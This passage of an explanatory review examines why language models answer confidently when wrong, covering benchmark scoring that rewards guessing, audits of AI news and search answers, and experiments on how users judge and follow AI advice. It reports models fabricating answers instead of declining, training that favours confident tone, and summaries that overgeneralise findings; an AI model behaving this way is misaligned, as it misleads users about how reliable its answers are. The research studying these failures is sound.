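The same experiments suggest that both conversational training and the chat format contribute to miscalibration. Developers first train a "base" model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In the small version of Llama 3.1, the further training raised accuracy from 62.8% to 68.8%, but it also increased the expected calibration error from 0.066 to 0.118. Putting the question in chat format increased the error again, to 0.167. Across the six models, the further training added an average of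 13 points to the error, and the chat format added nearly 3 more.

### Why models answer when they could decline

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known explanation, an argument about exams, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

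They trace some errors to the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they argue, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could still say "I don't know", and they also explain why it rarely does. Developers use standard tests, known as benchmarks, to compare and improve their models. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, and let *p* be the chance that the model's best guess is right.

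- If a wrong answer scores 0, a guess is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* on average, which beats 0 whenever *p* is above zero.
- If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), a guess is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which beats 0 exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, that is, when *p* > *t*.

Under the first rule, even a one-in-365 stab at a birthday is worth making. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They propose that benchmarks adopt the second rule and state *t* in the instructions. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

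*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis keeps a public leaderboard for it, which gives a fairly direct view of current models. In late 2026, the leader on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model got about 12% of questions wrong. On the other 9% or so, it declined to answer or gave only a partial answer. When it did not have the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one more than half the time (12 out of 21).

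The net score amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The same results look very different under other thresholds.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Score with 79% right and 12% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −29 |

For someone who needs to be 90% sure, answering this way is worse than not answering, which would score 0. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model told about the higher penalty might decline more often. Other models already decline far more readily. Artificial Analysis defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among responses that are not right. One version of Gemini 4 had a rate of 4%. A low rate does not show that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

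Kalai and colleagues make a convincing case about incentives, but they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it would guess less. Three of the four also worked at OpenAI, and blaming public benchmarks is convenient for a developer, even though it is free to train against other measures.

The argument also explains guessing better than it explains tone. A grader who looks only for the date would give "possibly 30 September" the same point as "30 September". Human ratings are a likelier cause of the missing "possibly". In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the human ratings behind this kind of training in *Relying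 on the Unreliable* and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite later work in which reward models favoured confident replies, whether or not they were correct. These findings concern earlier generations of models, and companies publish little about the ratings they use now.

### News answers and AI search

Recall questions are easy to mark because each has one right answer, but questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" also need sources and context. In a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters put news questions to four AI assistants in June and July 2025. The German broadcaster DW reported that the journalists judged more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The EBU (2025) found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant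 issue. Some 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

The figure for accuracy was less than half of the 45%, so the 45% is not an error rate. Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem. According to the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue, while every other assistant was below 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, Gemini contributed 18 of the 31 percentage points in the overall sourcing figure.

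Answers had already improved a little by then. A BBC study published in February 2025 found significant issues in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the larger study, according to the security association ASIS International. Companies have since replaced the models behind all these products, so these mid-2025 figures are no guide to today's error rate. A companion guide from the EBU and BBC lists "over-confident tone" among the ways the assistants went wrong, which makes this one of the few audits to treat wording as a fault in itself.

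Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers had a language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the pages that the overview cited. People rechecked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

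The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and the cited pages conflicted with one another on 1.4%. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Health was the topic with the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%.

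The 11% figure for unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers could not read posts on social media and video sites, which many overviews cite. On the most generous assumption about those posts, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed between the search and the check, so some correct forecasts counted as errors. Most importantly, an unsupported claim may still be true, because the study measured only whether a reader who opened the links would find the claim there.

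It also found that pages from reputable sources, such as newspapers and hospitals, were not much more likely than other pages to support the sentences that cited them.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit that the AI company Oumi did for the New York Times. Oumi searched for answers to SimpleQA, a public set of difficult factual questions. Of 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3 in early 2026, about 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% both gave the right answer and cited sources that fully supported everything else they said. A third of the individual claims lacked support, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found.

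The methods differ enough to explain much of this. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlight, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages, where a claim is more likely to find support. Oumi also used hard trivia questions, while Xu and colleagues used whatever people were searching for, half of it about sport. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, including checkers like the one it used here, so it stood to gain from an alarming result. According to The Decoder, Google told the press that Oumi's study had "serious holes", and objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble real searches. The 11% figure is probably the better guide to everyday use, while Oumi's figure of a third probably applies better to obscure questions where the reader checks only the highlighted passage.

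Earlier audits of other AI search tools found worse results. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, which found that between 50% and 90% of what the models wrote was not fully supported by the sources they cited. They also cite an audit of ChatGPT Search that found confident misattribution in most of the cases tested. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that "deep research" tools, which spend minutes reading many pages and then write a long report, were less overconfident than ordinary AI search, but that many of their statements still lacked support in the sources they listed. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems.

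### How few audits measure depth

A shallow answer lacks several things, and audits of citations check only for sources. Suppose an AI system gives the shallow answer about refreezing chicken and links to the USDA's page. The answer is right, the source is reputable and the page supports the claim, so it would pass almost every test described so far. The cook still wouldn't learn about the microwave or the two-hour limit from it.

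A few studies come closer to measuring depth. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, "providing context" was one of the criteria journalists applied, but the key findings give separate figures only for sourcing and accuracy. *DeepTRACE* tested AI search and deep research tools on questions that informed people disagree about. Both often gave one-sided answers, even though the deep research reports were longer.

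The clearest evidence that AI answers leave out the limits of a finding comes from scientific summaries. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It checked whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the originals, for instance by changing "the treatment was effective in these patients" to "the treatment is effective". Three of the models, including GPT-4o, did this in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all ten are now out of date.

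An overgeneralised summary falls between the two failings. If the treatment also works in other patients, the broader sentence is true and the reader has lost only the information about whom the researchers tested, but if it doesn't, she has a false belief. She can't tell which from the summary alone, so shallowness seems to lead directly to error here.

Auditing depth takes a lot of work because there is no simple answer key. Someone has to decide what a good answer to each question should contain, which is possible in some fields. Artificial Analysis also runs HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that graders mark against criteria written by physicians. The criteria can include a warning or an exception as well as a correct conclusion. A benchmark like this could report omissions separately from errors instead of combining them in a single overall score.

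### What rising accuracy fixes

Models are improving quickly at factual recall. An earlier snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard shows Claude Fable 5.1 with 67% right and a net score of 43, so about 24% of its answers were wrong. For Fable 5.2, that figure was 12%. The test did not get easier in the meantime, since version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy.

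The model held back on about 9% of questions both times, so the whole improvement came from more right answers. This is still a large gain for a reader who believes everything the model tells her. About 13% of Fable 5.2's full answers are wrong (12 out of 91), compared with 26% of its predecessor's. Her trust also becomes better calibrated without any effort, because the model sounds as confident as before but is right more often.

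A person using a more accurate model is no better at picking out wrong answers, and because she sees fewer of them, she has fewer chances to learn to recognize them. If better models encourage people to ask harder questions, the hard-easy effect suggests that some of the overconfidence will return.

Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee that an answer is easier to check. Oumi compared Google's AI Overviews for the same 158 questions before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share with the right answer rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that was both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Right answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56% of the total. (The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but those shares would be 42% and 60%.) The sample is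 small, and Oumi could not see all the pages Gemini had used. Some of the unsupported claims may have come from pages that the model used but did not cite, though a reader who follows the links can't find those pages either.

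## Experiments on how people judge whether an answer is right

A reader who cannot trace a claim to a source may still be able to judge from the answer itself whether to believe it. Audits cannot measure how well people do this. In the most detailed experiments on the question, Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each one was to be right. People did only a little better than chance. Their judgments depended strongly on how sure an answer sounded and how long it was, but neither helped them identify wrong answers.

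### Judging from the text alone

The two main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Each judged 40 answers. The 122 people in the first experiment read explanations in the models' ordinary style. Some of the answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The others came from a small version of GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions in a few words. All three models are now well out of date.

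For each question, the researchers recorded the model's answer and the probability it assigned to that answer. They then prompted the model again to explain the answer. Readers saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, they then chose an answer themselves. The researchers skipped this step for trivia questions, where readers might have been tempted to look up the answer.

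| Model | Questions | Share right | AUC of model confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 350 multiple-choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 350 multiple-choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 336 trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Chance would give an AUC of 0.5, so readers were much closer to guessing than to the models' own probabilities.

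Readers were also badly calibrated. For GPT-3.5, their expected calibration error was about 0.29, almost the same as that of Reader A, the invented reader in the first section who was 90% confident in every answer when only 60% were right. On the multiple-choice questions, the error came mainly from overconfidence. But the researchers had picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which is why the models got only half to two thirds of them right. Anyone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on everyday questions would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions affects AUC much less, because AUC compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. The experiment is therefore better evidence that readers cannot tell right answers from wrong ones than that they trust chatbots too much in general.

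On the multiple-choice questions, readers picked the model's answer 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, readers were right on 51% of questions and the model on 52%. With PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. When readers chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

These readers seem to have had some sense of when the model was wrong and some idea of the right answer. The model was right on about half of all the questions, but on only 39% of those where readers overruled it. Readers got 33% of those questions right. Choosing one of the other three answers at random would have got about 20% right, a third of the 61% that the model got wrong. Even so, readers were right less often than the model on these questions.

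Mercier and Sperber's theory of epistemic vigilance holds that people check new claims against what they already know. If so, better informed readers should judge answers better. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they expected to score on multiple-choice questions in each topic without help. With GPT-3.5, readers who expected to get more than half right had an AUC of 0.600 and the rest had 0.579. This difference was not reliable, and the two groups' calibration was practically the same. The result counts only weakly against the theory, because self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for a test of knowledge and probably few participants were experts in the topics covered. In earlier research, online workers without specialist training scored about 35% on similar questions, where guessing would give 25%.

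### Why an explanation gave so little away

A model's explanation doesn't sound less certain when its answer is wrong, even if the model tends to give wrong answers a lower probability. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is training on human ratings, since people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. The other is that a language model writes each word to fit the words before it, so once it has written "C", the most fitting continuation is a case for C. They compare this with the way people overrate an option after they have chosen it.

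The researchers tested neither idea, and both could be true. The second is especially relevant here because they gave the model its own answer and asked it to explain that answer, so readers saw something close to a one-sided argument. Many current models work through a problem before answering, and that working might show more uncertainty, but a user who sees only the final reply would not benefit.

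### How sure the answer sounds

In the second experiment, with 179 other participants, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of the answer. Each version came in three lengths: a long explanation, a short one, and a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Each participant saw a mixture of the nine styles, but saw each question in only one.

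Readers were more confident in "somewhat sure" answers than in "not sure" ones, and most confident in "sure" ones. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. The factor was above 100 for both increases in confidence with all three models, and anything above 10 counts as strong evidence. No other surface feature of AI answers has such firm experimental support. The result appeared with two kinds of question and agrees with the older experiments on financial advisers and on guessing people's weights.

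The design may have enlarged the effect, because the models changed their reasons along with their tone. One question asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. Its short "not sure" version added that "the carts may have different velocities before and after the collision", which may be true but is irrelevant to a question about the moment after. Readers who lost confidence may have been responding to the bad argument as well as to the hedge, and only the bare statements separate these two causes.

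Second, each reader saw both "I am sure" and "I am not sure" within about half an hour, so the difference was hard to miss. People using a chatbot that always sounds sure don't see that contrast. Fluency has stronger effects when it is unexpected, and the same may be true of certainty, in which case an always-confident chatbot would gain less from its tone than the experiment implies.

Some people also dislike an answer that sounds too sure. Witten (2025), in *AAU Research*, describes a master's thesis by Cecilie Ellegaard Jacobsen, Emma Holtegaard Hansen and Tania Argot at Aalborg University in Denmark. They built a chatbot on ChatGPT and had 24 participants ask it 20 yes/no questions on subjects such as music, health and physics. The chatbot answered either confidently or uncertainly, and called itself either "I" or "the system".

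Participants generally rated confident answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source when it sounded sure. But some became sceptical when it sounded too sure, especially if it could not back up its claims. "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately," one participant said. Another thought the chatbot was honest when it admitted it wasn't sure.

These reactions are consistent with the larger experiment, because Steyvers and colleagues report averages, and an average can rise while a minority moves the other way. With only 24 participants, the thesis gives almost no idea how large that minority is, and people's accounts of why they lost trust are weaker evidence than a record of what they believed. Still, these participants had a sensible complaint about confidence without support, which is close to the definition of a shallow answer.

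The Aalborg students also let participants see Google's top search result. Many used it to check the chatbot, and often trusted Google's result more even when the two gave the same answer. Familiarity with a source can evidently affect belief, so readers judge an answer by more than its wording.

### When the wording matches the model's confidence

Readers' sensitivity to certainty would be useful if a model sounded sure only when it had good reason to be. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of choosing the wording by comparing the model's confidence in its answer with two cut-off points. The reader gets the "not sure" wording if the confidence is at or below the lower point, "somewhat sure" if it is between the two, and "sure" if it is above the upper one.

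An invented set of 100 answers shows why this should help.

| Wording | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 32 | 8 |
| "Somewhat sure" | 15 | 15 |
| "Not sure" | 8 | 22 |

A reader who knows nothing about the subject could simply have more confidence in answers with surer wording. Pairing each of the 55 right answers with each of the 45 wrong ones gives 55 × 45 = 2,475 pairs. The right answer has the surer wording in 32 × (15 + 22) + 15 × 22 = 1,514 of them, and another 657 are ties, which count as half. The reader's AUC would be 1,842.5 ÷ 2,475, or about 0.74, so she would sort the answers about as well as the models in the experiment did.

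With the rule applied, readers' AUC and calibration error both improved for all three models compared with the ordinary explanations. Both measures moved closer to the model's, although readers generally remained less well calibrated than the model.

The researchers simulated the rule by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so nobody in the experiment used a system that followed it. They chose the cut-off points afterwards with an optimisation procedure, though they report that the results did not depend much on the exact values. The readers who made the selected judgements had also seen many mismatched answers, so they had no reason to think that "not sure" meant anything. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether people who used a matched system for months would learn to rely on its hedges or stop noticing them.

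When the researchers applied the rule, readers became better at judging the answers, but their own choices on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before. Knowing that "C" is doubtful doesn't tell you whether to choose A, B or D instead, and participants could not look anything up or reply "I don't know". Outside the experiment, a justified doubt is a reason to look up the answer or to say you don't know.

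### Length and the presence of reasons

The long explanations in the second experiment had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o. The short ones had between 24 and 34 words, and the bare statements had nine. Readers were more confident in long explanations than in short ones (a Bayes factor of 25) and more confident in short ones than in bare statements (a Bayes factor above 100).

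Reading a hundred words of reasoning made participants more confident than reading a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]," but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 means that the data fit "no difference" about four times better than a difference. Both AUCs are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned "sure" and "not sure" without regard to the model's confidence, which added noise.

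Steyvers and colleagues call this a length bias. The term may be a little too strong, because the long explanations usually contained more reasons, and it is sensible to be more confident in a claim that comes with reasons. But the models could produce reasons for anything. To separate length from content, a researcher would have to pad an answer without adding any argument. Steyvers and colleagues cite a study of peer review that comes close to this, in which longer reviews seemed more persuasive and informative even though the information was the same. They also cite Oppenheimer's paper on needlessly complex writing, which fits less well because it dealt with long words rather than long texts, and readers mostly judged the authors less favorably.

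Other studies examine whether the mere presence of an explanation persuades readers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models in place of human readers. A forecasting program predicted a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of the predictions, then acted as lay readers and judged how far off each prediction was.

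In the first of five experiments, these stand-in readers were right 35.8% of the time when they saw only the prediction and the data behind it, and they rated their confidence at 3.33 out of 5. When they also saw statistics about the prediction, accuracy was 41.7% and confidence 3.81. When a written explanation was added to the statistics, accuracy was 39.2% and confidence 3.92. None of the differences in accuracy was reliable. In a separate control experiment, Lukassen and colleagues found that the increase in confidence came from the presence of text, regardless of its content.

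This is weak evidence about people, because language models have their own biases as judges, including a preference for wordy text. Even setting that aside, most of the extra confidence in the first experiment came from the statistics, and the further rise with the prose was too small to be reliable.

The earlier research that Lukassen and colleagues review is more relevant because it includes human participants. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations led people to accept more of an AI system's incorrect recommendations without improving how well the person and system performed together. Shymanski and colleagues found that users were as satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content, as with explanations they could act on. But much of this research concerns charts and highlighted words that show which inputs influenced a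 classifier, and Steyvers and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether such aids help people make decisions. For ordinary prose answers, one set of experiments with three models gives good support to the claim that length raises confidence. The stronger claim, that any text at all would raise confidence as much, still needs to be tested with human readers and chatbot answers.

### Polish

Critics of chatbots mention eloquent prose more often than any other feature, but the evidence that it affects people's judgments is weaker than the evidence for certainty or length. The most direct test comes from Radboud University in the Netherlands, whose *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information.

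If fluency raised the ratings, the equal scores of the fluent, false chatbot and the curt, true one imply that truth raised them by about the same amount. Suppose that fluency adds *f* points to a baseline rating and truth adds *t* points. The fluent, false chatbot then scores the baseline plus *f*, and the curt, true one scores the baseline plus *t*, so equal scores mean that *f* = *t*. If users had been indifferent to truth, *t* would have been zero, and the fluent chatbot would have scored higher for any positive *f*.

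That is more encouraging than the headline result, but it may depend on the subject. Most readers know little about drug interactions or tax law that they could check an answer against, so *t* could shrink towards zero while *f* stayed the same. An experiment comparing familiar topics with obscure ones could test this.

Comparisons with human writing cast some doubt on how much polished writing increases belief. The Signpost (2023), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, describes an experiment that compared the opening sections of four Wikipedia articles, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, with dictionary articles ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. Participants found ChatGPT's versions clearer and more captivating, and spent less time reading them while understanding about as much. But they considered both equally credible, even when they knew which ChatGPT had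 written.

If clarity increased belief, readers should have found the clearer texts more credible, but they didn't. Perhaps Wikipedia's prose is already clear enough that slightly clearer writing makes no difference. Readers may also have been right to find the texts equally credible, since a chatbot is unlikely to make serious errors when explaining what Canada is. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether people can detect errors.

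Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports on a Purdue University study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained misinformation. That error rate comes from a much older model. According to the article, people tended to trust the answers anyway because they were polite and well written. But ChatGPT's answers were also much wordier than those from human programmers, so politeness, polish and length all differed at once, and any of them could have led people to trust the answers.

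### Manner, and what readers already believe

Researchers have also tested the effect of a chatbot's manner, with less consistent results. In *The Decision to Verify*, a warm style made users more likely to agree with wrong answers. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar likewise found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was wrong. But in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave participants a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to fall for its errors.

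Politeness, warmth and a conversational style are different things, so these findings needn't conflict, but they don't justify saying that a friendlier chatbot is always more misleading. What researchers measure also matters. *Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025), an online experiment on customer service, found that invented information lowered people's satisfaction, but less so when the chatbot seemed more human. A customer can be satisfied with a pleasant exchange without believing what the chatbot told her.

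These experiments all focus on the answer, but readers' own views may matter more. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to assess claims about the climate, then compared features of its replies with how credible participants found them. Differences between participants mattered most. Those who accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change closely, had used ChatGPT before or were younger found the replies more credible. Replies with a positive tone and richer content were also rated more credible after Wang controlled for these differences.

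The links with tone and content are only correlations. Participants held their own conversations with ChatGPT, so people who already liked it may have asked questions that drew fuller and more cheerful replies. The link with prior belief is easier to interpret, and it fits the view that people test a claim against what they already think. Testing claims this way can also lead people to doubt accurate answers. If ChatGPT's replies mostly followed the scientific consensus, the people who rejected that consensus were the least inclined to believe those accurate replies.

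## Experiments on following wrong AI advice

A reader may copy down an answer while giving it only a 60% chance of being right. To study how people act on wrong answers, as well as how they judge them, researchers have given participants AI advice that was wrong far more often than usual. Most participants followed the advice, and they rejected wrong advice only slightly more often than right advice. This was not clearly a mistake, because AI advice is usually right outside the laboratory.

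### A chatbot with hidden instructions

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

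In the first of three studies, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short rationale. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

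People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was instructed to be right and 31.5% when it was instructed to be wrong. The last two figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

The 80% figure covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* describes it more broadly, as the rate for people "who received AI help". Across all the puzzles where the chatbot would have been wrong, people consulted it and took its answer about 42% of the time. Shaw and Nave also report a figure of 73.2%, which again counts only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. That figure pools all three studies, including groups who worked under time pressure or for money.

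Of the people who asked the chatbot, 80% answered wrongly, but many would probably have done so without it. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach on their own, and those who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If those who used the chatbot were about as good at puzzles as the rest, about 54 in 100 would have been wrong anyway, and the chatbot misled about 26 more. This estimate is rough because people who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less.

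Participants with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77.0% on average against 65.3% for those who worked alone. Some of that extra confidence was justified, because they solved about 51% of the puzzles, some five points more than people working alone. The chatbot was right about half the time, and its right advice helped more than its wrong advice hurt. But their confidence was nearly 12 points higher, and it was not reliably lower among those who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot.

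### Cognitive surrender

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave propose a Tri-System Theory, which adds System 3, the reasoning an AI system does outside the brain. A person can use System 3 in two main ways. In cognitive offloading, she hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as she might with a calculator. In what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, she adopts the AI's answer as her own with little or no scrutiny. They expect that surrender is most likely when an answer is fluent, confident and easy to get. They also concede that it is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system may be the best choice.

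Surrender and offloading are hard to tell apart in practice. Shaw and Nave classified each case by its outcome, as surrender if the participant followed wrong advice and as offloading if the participant rejected it and solved the puzzle. But someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as a case of surrender, even though she had thought about it. Someone who distrusted the chatbot's answer and did all the work of solving the puzzle herself would count as a case of offloading. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that people adopt wrong answers, but weaker evidence about how little they think when they do.

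Differences between participants give the theory some support. In the first study, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to. But a simpler explanation would also fit these results, which is that chatbots are very convenient advisers and busy or trusting people rely on advisers. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) accept that the theory captures something important but argue that it faces significant challenges as currently framed, and they prefer a rival account called System 0.

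### Time pressure, pay and feedback

The second study had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third had 450 participants. About half of them learned immediately whether each answer was right and received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right one. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot after consulting it.

| Study and group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | AUC |
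|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with chatbot | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.56 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.53 |
| 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.48 |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.54 |
| 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 0.67 |

The last column shows AUC, calculated from the other two columns. For a choice between following and rejecting advice, with ties counted as half, AUC equals (1 + share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed) ÷ 2. Most of the values are slightly below the 0.59 or 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found when they asked readers how likely an AI answer was to be right. The methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but people seem no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when deciding whether to follow advice than when rating how likely it is to be right.

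With only 30 seconds, participants followed wrong advice at least as often as right advice. The difference from the group without a time limit was not statistically reliable, and some people may have run out of time. Rushed people also have more to gain from good advice. On the one puzzle that each participant had to do without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the time limit, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

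Pay and feedback had a larger effect. With them, people rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, and followed right advice slightly more often. This is the best evidence in the three studies that people can tell right advice from wrong when they have a reason to.

But pay and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone (64.2% against 42.4%). When the chatbot was wrong, these motivated participants solved 45.5%, about 19 points less than without it. Over right and wrong advice together they solved 63.3%, so access to a half-reliable chatbot no longer helped them, whereas it had raised the unmotivated group's accuracy from 42.4% to 49.6%. People who are willing to think for themselves apparently need a more accurate assistant to benefit from consulting it.

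Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so their study can't show which of the two mattered. Other researchers tested pay and feedback separately in later experiments.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

These puzzle studies scored answers as right or wrong and did not record whether participants would have preferred not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people suspended judgement. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let participants decline to answer.

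The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. In Study 1a, participants could question it live. From Study 1b onwards, they saw one of three recorded answers. The uniform is red and white, but the answers described it as blue, as yellow with black trim, and as white with dark blue trim. In Studies 1 to 3, participants chose whether to see the AI's answer, and in Study 4 it appeared automatically. Studies 2 to 4 put money at stake for half the participants.

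| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

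"I don't know" answers almost disappeared in every study when AI was available. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence without stakes rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Extra guessing cannot explain that fall. The percentages are shares of all six questions, so guessing instead of saying "I don't know" cannot lower a score. The AI must have led people to abandon answers that they knew or could have worked out. In Study 4, participants without money at stake scored 7%, about the same as someone who copied every recorded answer. One recorded answer, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, counted as right, so copying would have given a score of about 6%, or 11% if the markers also accepted the answer "white with dark blue trim".

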